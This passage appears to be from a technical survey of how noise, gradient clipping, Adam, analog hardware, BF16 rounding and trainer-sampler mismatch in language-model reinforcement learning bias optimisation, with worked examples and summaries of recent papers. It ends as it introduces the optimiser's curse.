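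A second problem with the claim about time spent in quiet regions is that it assumes the parameters have had time to settle. Ignashin and colleagues find that in nearly flat directions the variance keeps growing roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A real run may therefore end long before the share of time spent in each region matches the stationary distribution.

They tested the steep directions on a language model with 6.6 million parameters, using 50 runs from the same starting point at each of three step sizes. As in the label-noise calculation, the spread was nearly the same in directions of different curvature and grew in proportion to the step size. The usual random walk underestimated the spread by more as the step size rose, while the corrected formula remained close.

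Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, track the mean and covariance of the parameters throughout training, so they don't need a stationary distribution. In their equations the mean descends L + ½tr(CH), where C is the current covariance. This agrees with both the shift on a lopsided loss and the label-noise penalty. They compared the equations with 256 runs of a small digit classifier over 200 steps. The predicted mean matched the measured mean to within measurement error, and at low and moderate noise the predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured value. The theory failed with very small batches, because rare large deviations dominated the spread.

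### One pass or many

If noise leads training to better solutions, small batches should have an advantage beyond needing less computation per step. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2024) by comparing training on fresh data with training on repeated data at several batch sizes.

| Model | Fresh data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images | 50,000 of those images |
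| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet, 10 passes with random crops and flips | A tenth of ImageNet |
| GPT-2-small, 124 million parameters | C4, a collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

With repeated data, large batches were ahead at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower test loss. With fresh data, larger batches had the lower loss at every stage. These comparisons are per step, which favours large batches because they use more examples in each step. Per example, larger batches did worse on CIFAR-5m. But large batches had the same per-step advantage with repeated data and still fell behind, so that advantage doesn't explain the difference between the two settings.

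In one GPT-2 run, Vyas and colleagues then raised the batch size from 64 to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the same curve, shifted in time, as a run that had used 512 from the start. The model's predictions also became as similar to those of a large-batch run as the predictions of two large-batch runs with different random seeds are to each other. So with fresh data, the noise had slowed progress without leading the model to a different kind of solution.

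This is good evidence that noise does not improve test loss in one-pass training, at least for models of this size. It is weaker evidence against noise-induced movement. In the model ab, sliding along the valley changes the sharpness without changing any prediction, so comparing losses and predictions cannot detect it. The language model was also trained with Adam, and the theorems above do not apply to Adam.

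Later work on repeated data supports the other half of the contrast. Yang and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with step sizes from 0.002 to 0.1 and batches of 10 to 500, repeating each setting 20 times. At various points they switched to full-batch gradient descent to see which valley the parameters were in. With stronger noise, the parameters kept moving between valleys for longer and ended in flatter ones, but test accuracy varied only slightly.

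Flatness may still matter after a single pass over the data. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) cites findings that link sharpness during pretraining to how much performance a model loses when engineers later compress its weights to fewer bits or train it on new data. The paper also shows that minibatch noise adds a penalty on gradient variance to SGD with momentum, which reuses past gradients. For Adam, the effect of noise on sharpness depends on the batch size and on how long past gradients influence the updates, so noise does not always favour flatness.

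## Clipped and sign-based updates under skewed noise

On a parabola, plain SGD settles around the minimum whatever the noise looks like, because the average update is zero only there. This no longer holds when the optimiser alters each gradient estimate before using it. Clipping shortens long estimates, and sign-based methods keep only the sign of each coordinate. If the noise is skewed, so that its large errors fall mostly on one side, both methods remove more from that side. The optimiser then settles around a point away from the minimum, even with smaller steps.

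### What clipping does and why it is used

Clipping with threshold c replaces a gradient estimate ĝ with

clip(ĝ) = ĝ · min(1, c/|ĝ|).

Clipping shortens any gradient estimate longer than a threshold c to length c, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter estimates unchanged. Its main purpose is stability, because one unusual batch can produce a gradient many times the normal size, and a single step along it can undo a lot of training.

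The other purpose is privacy. Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single training example has much influence on the finished model. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips the gradient of each example separately, averages the results and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the threshold. Without clipping, one example could have an unlimited effect, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. (Reinforcement learning also clips probability ratios, which is a different operation.)

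Clipping the exact gradient is fairly harmless because it shortens a step without changing its direction. Gradient descent takes longer but can still reach a minimum. Clipping is more harmful when the gradient is noisy.

### A parabola with skewed noise

Let f(x) = x²/2, which has gradient x and its minimum at x = 0. Each gradient estimate is x plus an error, which is +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The errors have mean zero and standard deviation 3. Minimising f with these estimates is the same problem as estimating the mean of data that equal 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1.

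Now clip at 2. At the minimum, the possible estimates are 9 and −1. Clipping turns the 9 into a 2 and leaves the −1 alone, so the average is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7. SGD subtracts this, and x rises until

0.1 × 2 + 0.9(x − 1) = 0,

which gives x = 7/9, or about 0.78. For any threshold c up to 9, the same calculation puts the resting point at 1 − c/9.

| Update rule | Resting point |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD, or clipping at 9 or more | 0 |
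| Clipping at 5 | 0.44 |
| Clipping at 2 | 0.78 |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Sign only | 1 |

A clipping threshold of 9 or more removes the bias because it leaves both estimates at the minimum unchanged. If the update uses only the sign, x rises between −9 and 1, where most estimates are negative, and falls above 1, where all of them are positive. It therefore settles at 1, where the median estimate, x − 1, is zero.

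Plain SGD finds the mean of the data, and the sign update finds the median. Clipping finds a point between them, the minimum of the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) develops the link between clipped SGD and the median gradient.

The size of the bias depends heavily on whether clipping comes before or after averaging. With a batch of ten examples averaged and then clipped at 2, the resting point is only about 0.016, because averaging makes the noise smaller and less skewed. If each example is clipped first, as DP-SGD requires, the resting point stays at 0.78 for any batch size. Ordinary training with large batches is therefore much less exposed to this bias than private training.

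### How large the bias can be

Knowing the noise level is not enough to choose a safe threshold. In *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) show that for every threshold up to 2σ, there is a smooth loss with gradient noise of standard deviation at most σ for which the true gradient is at least σ/12 at every resting point of clipped SGD. Their example is a parabola with two-valued noise, much like the one above, and its resting point lies between about 0.12σ and 0.27σ from the minimum.

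For larger thresholds the corresponding bound is σ²/(6c). The printed theorem has the condition c ≤ 2σ, but its heading and proof concern large thresholds. As c grows, the construction makes the rare error larger and rarer, so that clipping always affects it. The bound is consistent with the table, where the noise is fixed and so a high enough threshold is safe.

Koloskova and colleagues also prove a guarantee of the same size. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and the step size η is at most 1/(9L). Then the smallest expected gradient length during T steps is at most a constant times

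min(σ, σ²/c) + σ√(ηL) + √(F/(ηT)) + F/(ηTc),

where F is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Smaller steps reduce the second term and longer training reduces the last two. Neither affects the first, which is the clipping bias. In their experiments, on a 100-dimensional quadratic and on logistic regression, smaller steps led to smaller gradients without clipping but not with it.

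A bias b in the average gradient moves the resting point by b/h, where h is the curvature, and adds b²/(2h) to the loss, so it does the most damage where the loss is nearly flat. *Weak-Lᵅ Noise, Strong Guarantees* (2026) tested this on a small regression problem by adding skewed noise along the flattest direction. With a fixed clipping threshold, the error stopped falling at a plateau, which was lower for higher thresholds.

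Clipping also favours common data over rare data with large gradients. In the worked example, it moves the answer towards 1, the value of nine in ten data points, and away from the rare −9. Koloskova and colleagues cite experiments with private training in which under-represented classes had larger gradients, so clipping reduces the influence of those classes more than others.

### Symmetric noise

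Private training often works well even with small clipping thresholds, which is puzzling if clipping is so harmful. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) proposed that this is because real gradient noise is close to symmetric. The paper first showed how clipping can fail when the noise is asymmetric. With data points at −3, −3 and 9, the mean is 1, but SGD with a clipping threshold of 1 moves away from the mean and settles at −2.5.

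They then proved that if the noise is symmetric, the average clipped gradient never points against the true gradient g. Its component along g is at least

min(|g|, ¾c) × P(|noise| < c/4).

When the noise is symmetric, clipping slows training by a factor that depends on how often the noise is small, but does not move the resting point. If the noise is never small, training can stall. For example, with two data points at −3 and 3 and a threshold of 1, the noise is symmetric but never small, and the average clipped gradient is zero everywhere between −2 and 2. In that range, SGD has no average drift towards the minimum at 0.

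To see whether real gradients are symmetric, Chen and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks with DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a clipping threshold of 1. They plotted the gradients of individual examples projected onto random planes. The plots were lopsided before training and became more symmetric over the epochs. The angles between individual gradients and the true gradient were spread about evenly around a right angle.

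This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because random low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look like a symmetric bell curve even when the data are skewed in some directions, and the bias depends on the direction of the gradient. Chen and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a recurrent language model did best with a threshold near 10, which may mean its gradients were less symmetric.

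One proposed remedy for skewed noise is to add Gaussian noise *before* clipping. This smooths the sharp cut-off, and the bias falls in proportion to 1/k², where k is the standard deviation of the added noise. In the worked example with a threshold of 2, noise with k = 10 reduces the shift from 0.78 to about 0.11. But the average pull back towards the resting point becomes about six times weaker and the clipped estimates vary more, so the parameter scatters much more widely.

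Symmetry in the noise protects sign updates in a similar way. These updates are useful when many machines train one model, because each machine needs to send only one bit per parameter. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) gives an example in which the true gradient is 4.1 but nine in ten estimates are negative. But if the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the sign is wrong at most half the time, even when the gradient is very small. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) describes the remaining effect of such noise as a smaller effective step size instead of a constant bias.

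In *Nonlinear Stochastic Gradient Descent and Heavy-tailed Noise*, Armacki, Yu and colleagues (2024) prove a single theorem that covers clipping, signs, normalisation and coarse rounding. If the noise is symmetric and has positive density around zero, the squared gradient shrinks at a rate of about t^(−1/4), even if the noise has infinite variance. If part of the noise is asymmetric, they guarantee only that training comes near a stationary point.

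Sign updates can also fail without skewed noise. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) constructs a two-parameter loss on which every sign vector is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the sum of the parameters never changes, even with exact gradients. Error feedback fixes this by storing what each step discards and adding it to the next gradient.

### Choosing the threshold

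If the noise never exceeds a known size s, any clipping threshold c above s is safe. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2026) shows that the average clipped gradient then keeps at least a fraction 1 − s/c of its usual downhill component. With suitably shrinking steps, training reaches points with arbitrarily small gradients, even if Gaussian noise is added after clipping. The worked example meets this condition with s = 9. In practice s may be unknown or very large, since a single outlier in the dataset can raise it.

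A popular alternative in private training is to set the threshold from the data, for example at the 90th percentile of the current gradient sizes. This saves tuning but does not remove the bias. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) gives a counterexample that includes the parabola above, shifted by one. Near the minimum, nine gradients in ten have size |x − 1|, so this becomes the threshold. Once the tenth is clipped to this size, the gradients differ only in sign. As x approaches 1, the threshold shrinks to zero and training settles at 1, as far from the minimum as with the sign update.

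Shulgin's remedy is to clip a smaller and smaller share of the gradients as training proceeds. If the noise has finite variance, and both the clipped share and the step size shrink as 1/√t, the average squared gradient falls at about the usual SGD rate. The proof assumes the exact percentile is known at each step. The schedule also conflicts with privacy, because a higher clipping threshold requires more added noise.

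Where privacy is not a concern, the clipping threshold can grow with the planned length of the run. *Weak-Lᵅ Noise, Strong Guarantees* found that the error then kept falling over all the run lengths it tested. Raising the threshold reduces bias but increases variance, and *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) describes this trade-off for noise with different tails.

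### When clipping is worth its bias

Clipping helps most when the run is short and the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few errors are far larger than the rest. In *Clipped or Unclipped?*, Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) compare clipped and unclipped SGD when the method returns the average of its positions. They study how large the error can be, allowing a small probability δ that it is larger.

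If the noise is known only to have finite variance, the bound grows as 1/√δ without clipping, but only as √log(4/δ) with a well-chosen clipping threshold. At δ = 0.001 these factors are about 32 and 2.9, so clipping makes a big difference to the worst runs. If the noise also has a finite moment of some order above 2, clipping improves only a term that shrinks faster than the main error, so the improvement hardly matters in a long enough run.

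A fixed clipping threshold can do harm even when it causes no bias. For Gaussian noise on a parabola, Suvorikova and colleagues show that any fixed threshold increases the long-run variance of the averaged result. Their formula gives an increase of about 11% for a threshold of one standard deviation. The variance rises because clipping weakens the pull towards the minimum more than it reduces the noise.

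Clipping was also tested on real data, a log of 12.4 million recommendations from an online shop. The task was to predict clicks under a different recommendation policy, which required importance weights as large as 12,500. The gradient threshold was 5, chosen on separate validation runs and then kept fixed. At the run length used for tuning, the error in the worst 5% of runs was 0.63 times as large with clipping as without it. The ratio rose to 0.79 after 4.2 million samples and 1.89 after 33.6 million, because unclipped SGD kept improving while the clipped version was approaching the wrong point.

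### From clipping to Adam

Adam dampens large gradients without clipping them, because a large gradient increases √v, the number Adam divides it by. Each step updates v to β₂v + (1 − β₂)ĝ². If β₂ were zero, Adam without momentum would divide each gradient by its own size, giving the sign update, which rests at 1 in the worked example. With β₂ very close to 1, the divisor hardly changes from step to step, and Adam behaves like SGD with a rescaled step.

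The shift for β₂ near 1 follows from a short calculation. The current gradient contributes (1 − β₂)ĝ² to v, which lowers 1/√v by about (1 − β₂)ĝ²/(2v^(3/2)). Multiplying by ĝ and setting the average update to zero gives, on a parabola with curvature 1,

x ≈ (1 − β₂) E[e³] / (2B E[e²]),

where e is the noise from one example and B is the batch size. Momentum changes this slightly. For symmetric noise E[e³] is zero, and so is the shift. In the worked example E[e³] = 72 and E[e²] = 9, so the shift is 0.004 for single examples at the common setting β₂ = 0.999. It comes from the correlation between numerator and denominator that Nayak and colleagues corrected for.

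Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, prove that this effect can occur when the loss is the squared distance from a data point that takes one of two values, as in the worked example. With step sizes that shrink to zero at a suitable rate, Adam converges to the minimum at every batch size if and only if the data are symmetric, which for two distinct values means that they are equally likely. SGD converges to the minimum whether or not the data are symmetric.

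They also bound the error for strongly convex losses with bounded data, provided that Adam's parameters stay bounded. The bound is one constant times (1 − β₂)/B plus another times √η. The first term scales like the formula above and does not shrink with the step size. For β₂ = 0.95 and a batch size of 32, (1 − β₂)/B is 1/640, so if the constants are similar, the first term is larger only at step sizes below about 1/410,000. This threshold is lower for larger batches.

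For neural networks, the comparison between Adam and the median gradient is only an analogy. Their losses are not convex, so the theorem does not apply, and Koloskova and colleagues warn that convergence results for Adam do not directly apply to clipped SGD, or vice versa. The calculation still gives a reason to measure the third moment of the minibatch noise in each coordinate and compare it with the variance.

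## Hardware and arithmetic with one-sided errors

Hardware and number formats can alter gradient estimates by accident, whereas clipping and Adam do so on purpose. An optimiser with the right gradient formula can then still make errors that fall mostly on one side. This happens on analog chips, in 16-bit arithmetic, and in reinforcement learning systems that compute the same probabilities on two different engines.

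### Weights that rise more easily than they fall

Digital chips use a lot of energy moving weights between memory and processor. Analog chips avoid this by storing each weight as the electrical conductance of a small device and changing it in place with pulses. But an upward pulse and a downward pulse of the same nominal size change the conductance by different amounts.

Suppose the device multiplies intended increases by q₊ and intended decreases by q₋. A positive gradient estimate then lowers the weight by ηĝq₋, and a negative one raises it by η|ĝ|q₊. One formula covers both cases:

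θ ← θ − ηĝF − η|ĝ|G, with F = ½(q₋ + q₊) and G = ½(q₋ − q₊).

F only rescales the step. The last term depends on the size of the estimate but not its sign, so positive and negative errors do not cancel. At the true minimum, where ĝ averages zero, the weight therefore still moves by −ηG·E|ĝ| on average.

Suppose upward weight updates are multiplied by 1.1 and downward ones by 0.9, and the gradient estimate at the minimum is +1 or −1 with equal chance. With step size η, the weight then falls by 0.9η or rises by 1.1η, an average rise of 0.1η per step. On a parabola with curvature 1, the weight settles 0.1 above its value at the minimum, whatever the step size. Quadrupling the batch size only halves the noise, and so only halves this offset.

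In real devices the responses depend on the weight's current value. As the weight rises, upward pulses typically weaken and downward pulses strengthen, so the two are equal at a symmetric point. The extra term pushes the weight towards this point, which produces the penalty that Wu and colleagues identified, with strength E|ĝ| at the minimum. If q₊ = 1 − θ/τ and q₋ = 1 + θ/τ, where τ sets the device's range, then F = 1, G = θ/τ and the penalty is E|ĝ|θ²/(2τ). This is ordinary weight decay, except that the gradient noise sets its strength. With τ = 1, curvature 1, noise of ±1 and a minimum at 0.5, the weight settles at 0.25, halfway between the minimum and the symmetric point at 0.

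The general theorem covers only minima close to the symmetric point. It shows where the average update nearly vanishes, but does not prove that SGD converges there.

The bias arises only when updates are noisy and the minimum lies away from the symmetric point. Wu and colleagues propose Residual Learning, which divides each weight between two devices, W and P, so that neither meets both conditions. The effective weight is W + γ(P − s), where s is the symmetric point of P and γ is a constant. Noisy gradients update P, and W moves in the direction of P − s, gradually taking over what P has accumulated. Once W reaches the minimum, the best value for P is s, where upward and downward pulses have equal effects. W may still be far from its own symmetric point, but its updates come from P, whose fluctuations die out as the step size shrinks. The method requires knowing s, which engineers can find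 by applying upward and downward pulses in turn.

It also slows convergence. Let κ be the ratio of the largest response to the smallest. After K steps the error is of order 1/K, up to logarithmic factors, as with ordinary SGD, but its upper bound also has a factor of κ⁴. A hard case shows that this method cannot avoid a factor of at least κ². For responses between 0.9 and 1.1, κ⁴ and κ² are only 2.2 and 1.5, but for κ = 4 they are 256 and 16.

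Wu and colleagues tested Residual Learning in simulations, not on a physical chip. With a strongly asymmetric device, ResNet-18 reached 81.1% accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-100 with digital SGD, 69.0% with analog SGD and 76.2% with Residual Learning. But Residual Learning did worse than plain analog SGD with a different response curve and the larger ResNet-50, reaching 79.8% compared with 81.4%.

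### Rounding errors that do not cancel

Most language-model training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps seven binary digits after the leading 1. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/32 apart. Rounding to the nearest number errs upwards about as often as downwards if the discarded digits are random, but they are not always random.

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced the cause of a failure that users had reported for more than two years. GPT-2 models trained in BF16 with flash attention, a memory-saving way to compute attention, learned normally for several thousand steps before the loss exploded.

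Attention computes each token's output as a weighted average of value vectors from the tokens it can see. Each weight is the exponential of a score, divided by the sum of all the exponentials. To avoid overflow, the program first subtracts the largest score from every score, so the highest-scoring token's exponential is exactly 1. If several tokens tie for the highest score, each has an exponential of exactly 1, and the program adds their value vectors without rescaling them.

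If two such values lie between −2 and −4, where BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart, their sum lies between −4 and −8, where the spacing is 1/32. The sum is therefore either a BF16 number or exactly halfway between two. The usual tie-breaking rule would round halfway cases up and down equally often. But the other tokens add small remainders, and when these are also negative, every halfway case rounds to the more negative number.

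In Qiu and Yao's example, the exact sum is −4.70399, just past −4.703125, the halfway point between two adjacent BF16 numbers. It rounds to −4.71875, giving an error of −0.0148. If the two large values had added up to a BF16 number, rounding would have dropped only the remainder, giving an error of about +0.0009. If both cases are equally common, the average error is about −0.007.

This error reaches the weights through the backward pass, which computes the gradients. For each token, flash attention multiplies the output by the loss gradient with respect to it and sums over features. In the affected features that gradient was also negative, so an output that was too negative made the sum too large. The resulting error in the gradient of the query weights (which help compute the scores) is a sum of matrices, one per token, each multiplied by that token's error. Because these matrices were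 similar across tokens and training steps, the errors accumulated in one direction. The query weights and the model's internal activations grew until the loss exploded, despite gradient clipping.

The evidence for this chain is good because Qiu and Yao intervened at several points, replaying the same batches in the same order:

- Using flash attention only in the second layer was enough to cause the failure, and replacing it only there was enough to prevent it.
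- Computing the weighted sum of values in 32-bit precision prevented the failure.
- Computing the outputs of six attention heads in higher precision also prevented it.

The fix keeps the 16-bit format. When the highest score is tied, the program subtracts a multiple of that score, such as twice its value, if the score is positive, or zero if it is negative, instead of the score itself. The weights are ratios of exponentials, so this does not change them in exact arithmetic, but no exponential now equals 1. Subtracting a small fixed constant does not work, because it creates new systematic rounding errors.

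With the fix, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion, with both AdamW and Muon, and a larger one trained for 100,000 steps with AdamW. Qiu and Yao caution that they analysed one failure, and that other models or 8-bit formats may fail for other reasons.

### Two engines that disagree about probabilities

In reinforcement learning of language models, a fast inference engine usually samples the text and a separate trainer computes the gradients. Even with the same weights, they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. In one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, while 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2. They therefore assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The gap widens if the inference engine uses lower-precision numbers for speed or weights that are several updates old.

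Copying the weights can also widen the gap between the trainer and the sampler. Near 0.01, BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, while a typical update in this kind of training changes a weight by about a millionth. If the trainer keeps 32-bit weights and sends the sampler a BF16 copy, many updates can pass before a weight in the copy changes. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that most updates are lost to rounding and offers an unbiased fix.

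To see how a mismatch biases the policy gradient, let p be the trainer's probability for a token and q the sampler's. Each sampled token contributes its advantage A times its score, ∇log p. If tokens came from p, the average score would be zero, because

Σ p∇log p = ∇Σp = ∇1 = 0.

A constant reward would then teach the model nothing. But the tokens come from q, under which the average score is generally not zero. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, split the expected update at each position in the text into two parts:

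E[A × score] = E[A] × E[score] + Cov(A, score).

All the averages are over q. The covariance carries the information about which tokens led to higher rewards. The other part, called drift, pulls the trainer towards the sampler where the expected advantage is positive and pushes it away where the expected advantage is negative.

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the trainer gives the first a probability of p = 0.50 while the sampler gives it q = 0.51. Every response earns a reward of 1. With respect to the first token's logit (the number from which the model computes its probability), the score is 0.5 for the first token and −0.5 for the second. The average update is 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01, even though neither token earns more than the other. If q stayed at 0.51, the drift would stop when p reached 0.51. But the sampler keeps receiving the trainer's new weights, so if its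 rounding still favours the first token, q rises above p again and p continues to increase.

Many algorithms subtract the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. This reduces the drift but does not remove it, because the expected advantage is still positive once success has become likely and negative after a mistake.

Small errors also add up over a long text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, show that the bias equals the average, over texts from the trainer's distribution, of

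(e^(−Δ) − 1) × reward × score,

where Δ is the sum of all the token-level differences log p − log q and the score is that of the whole text. Rare tokens contribute most. If the two engines' logits differ by at most ε, a token's log-probability differs by at most about 2ε(1 − p), which is nearly zero for a token the model is sure of. The errors on rare tokens also tend to have the same sign, because the sampler picks a rare token more often when it overestimates that token's probability.

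### What importance weights cost

The importance weight that removes the mismatch bias is the product of the ratios p/q for all tokens in a response. It averages 1, but its variance grows rapidly with length. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent and roughly normal with standard deviation s, the weight's mean square after T tokens is about e^(s²T). With s = 0.03, the mean square is about 2.5 for 1,000 tokens and 8,100 for 10,000 tokens. A few responses then dominate the gradient estimate.

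Weighting each token by its own ratio avoids the long product, but it corrects only the choice of the next token, not the probability of reaching that point in the text. Even single ratios can be extreme, especially in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio as

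p/q = p + (1 − p)r,

where r is the token's odds according to the trainer divided by its odds according to the sampler. In one trained mixture-of-experts model, r averaged about 7 but its mean square was 9.2 million. Exact token weights raised their bound on the gradient's mean squared error to more than 20 times its value without them.

Most systems therefore truncate the weights, for example at 2. This limits the variance but brings back some of the drift. As with gradient clipping under skewed noise, the error is one-sided, because truncation lowers large weights and leaves small ones unchanged. A fixed cap also acts mostly on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. If r = 3, a token with p = 0.1 has a weight of 2.8, which a cap of 2 would cut, while a token with p = 0.99 has a weight of 1.02.

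Yu and colleagues instead cap the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, so that the same disagreement in odds triggers the cap however confident the model is. This gave the best average score over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three models. But the margin λ(1 − p) needs a minimum size. Without one, the average in one comparison fell from 34.8 to 29.0, because for nearly certain tokens the margin was smaller than the rounding in the stored log-probabilities.

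Marek and Ryabinin avoid importance weights by using score centering, which subtracts the average score under the sampler from the score of each sampled token. This sets the drift to zero at every position. The sampler's 128 most likely tokens are enough to compute the correction. The remaining covariance uses the sampler's distribution instead of the trainer's, so the result is not the exact policy gradient.

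### Mismatch, precision or learning rate

When the trainer and the inference engine compute mismatched probabilities, runs often improve for hundreds of steps and then collapse, and researchers have disagreed about the cause. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blamed the BF16 number format. The older FP16 format keeps ten binary digits instead of seven, so it rounds eight times as finely, although it covers a narrower range. Using FP16 in both engines nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms and model families. Importance weights still optimise the trainer's policy, even though users get text from the inference engine, and switching to FP16 also addresses this problem.

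Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argued that the learning rate matters more than precision. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed after about 300 steps. Most versions of importance weighting only delayed the collapse, and they report that changing the precision was not enough to prevent it. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch between the two engines small, which suggests that the mismatch is not just a fixed property of the engines.

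Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on the bias, and this bound grows with the square of the response length. In their runs the average response jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, which raises the bound at least ninefold. They halve the learning rate repeatedly and use this jump to time the halvings. But their measure of mismatch sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so some of its growth may be due to longer responses alone.

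*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the mismatch most directly. It introduced VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit, and compared it with a standard engine. With a basic policy gradient and a 30-billion-parameter model, the standard run began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the run with VeXact reached 0.753.

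A smaller model trained with GRPO, which compares several responses to each prompt, gave a similar result. The matched run kept a reward of about 0.93. The reward eventually fell to nearly zero when the trainer recomputed the probabilities of the sampled tokens, and to about 0.4 when it used the sampler's recorded probabilities. Truncating token weights and also discarding responses with a large total mismatch brought training close to the matched run.

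These experiments show that the mismatch was necessary for collapse in those settings, but they do not rule out the learning-rate explanation. If collapse requires both a mismatch and updates large enough to compound it, removing either one will prevent it. Better precision also does not always help. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a small pilot with a robot-control policy in which keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights did not prevent collapse at the usual learning rate, although each setting had only one run.

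Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, offer a partial reconciliation. They separate the numerical difference between the engines from the policy lag caused by the sampler's out-of-date weights. The numerical difference stayed roughly constant during training, but a biased update increased the next lag, which in turn biased the next update. A higher learning rate strengthens this feedback loop.

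In one experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, using a sampler that either had 8-bit weights or kept its initial weights throughout. Training without either problem raised test accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
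| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

So the best correction depends on the source of the mismatch. But 40 steps are too few to show whether the numerical difference grows later in training, as the runs in *Beyond Precision* suggest it does. Engineers can also reduce that difference at its source without building identical engines. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) proposes making both engines round at the same places in the computation.

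### A sign law for entropy

Some mismatches are deliberate. Many systems drop unlikely tokens when they sample, or use a temperature (a setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen) that the trainer does not apply. In these cases, theory can predict the direction of the drift.

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) studies entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It calls a sampler sharper than the policy if q/p, the ratio of the sampler's probability to the policy's, never falls as p rises. Dropping the least likely tokens or using a temperature below 1 makes a sampler sharper. With a sharper sampler, adding a positive constant to every advantage pulls the policy towards the sampler and lowers the policy's entropy, while adding a negative constant raises it. With a temperature above 1, both effects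 reverse.

The law holds on average and to first order in the step size. Under exact sampling the constant has no such effect, though entropy can still fall for other reasons. The law also does not predict the effect of ordinary rounding, which may make the sampler neither sharper nor flatter.

Advantages within a group usually sum to zero, but many losses weight every token equally, so long responses count for more and a constant can still arise. Suppose two correct responses have 500 tokens each and two wrong ones have 1,500 each. Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, but the average over tokens is −0.25, which raises entropy with a sharper sampler. If the wrong responses exceed the length limit and the trainer drops them from the loss but still counts them in the group average, the average over tokens becomes +0.5 and entropy falls.

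Wang and colleagues confirmed both directions on a 2-billion-parameter model and found that they reversed at a temperature of 1.2. Exact sampling almost eliminated the difference between the two ways of treating overlong responses, but token-level importance weights left 98% of it. When the sampler only drops unlikely tokens, the ratio p/q is the same for every remaining token at a given position, so the weights only rescale the drift. The remedy that worked was to compute the trainer's probabilities over the sampler's restricted set of tokens, which is mathematically equivalent to score centering.

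A 9-billion-parameter model had reached 78.7% accuracy after 20 training steps without this correction. Ten more steps without it lowered accuracy to 75.3%, while ten steps with it raised accuracy to 84.2%. Part of that gain may be recovery from damage done in the first 20 steps.

Setting the average advantage over tokens to zero worked about as well over those ten steps, but not in longer runs of the smaller model. Wrong responses tended to contain more of the less certain text, where the drift is stronger, so entropy was still pushed upward, and more strongly as it rose. The adjustment delayed the explosion in entropy by only 17 or 18 steps. With the restricted set of tokens, entropy stayed bounded for all 100 steps and accuracy reached 69.2%.

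## Choosing and judging with the same noisy sample

Unbiased estimates can still mislead when a procedure uses the same noisy sample to choose among options and to judge its choice. The judgement is too favourable on average, because the procedure tends to choose options whose errors make them look better than they are. This happens when a team picks the best of several models and judges it on the same data. It also happens within a single training step, when an optimiser takes both a direction and a step size from one minibatch.

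### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. Each score averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Someone who picks the top-scoring option and expects it to be worth its score will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average, although no other choice would have been better. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their simulated figures, but this pattern remained.

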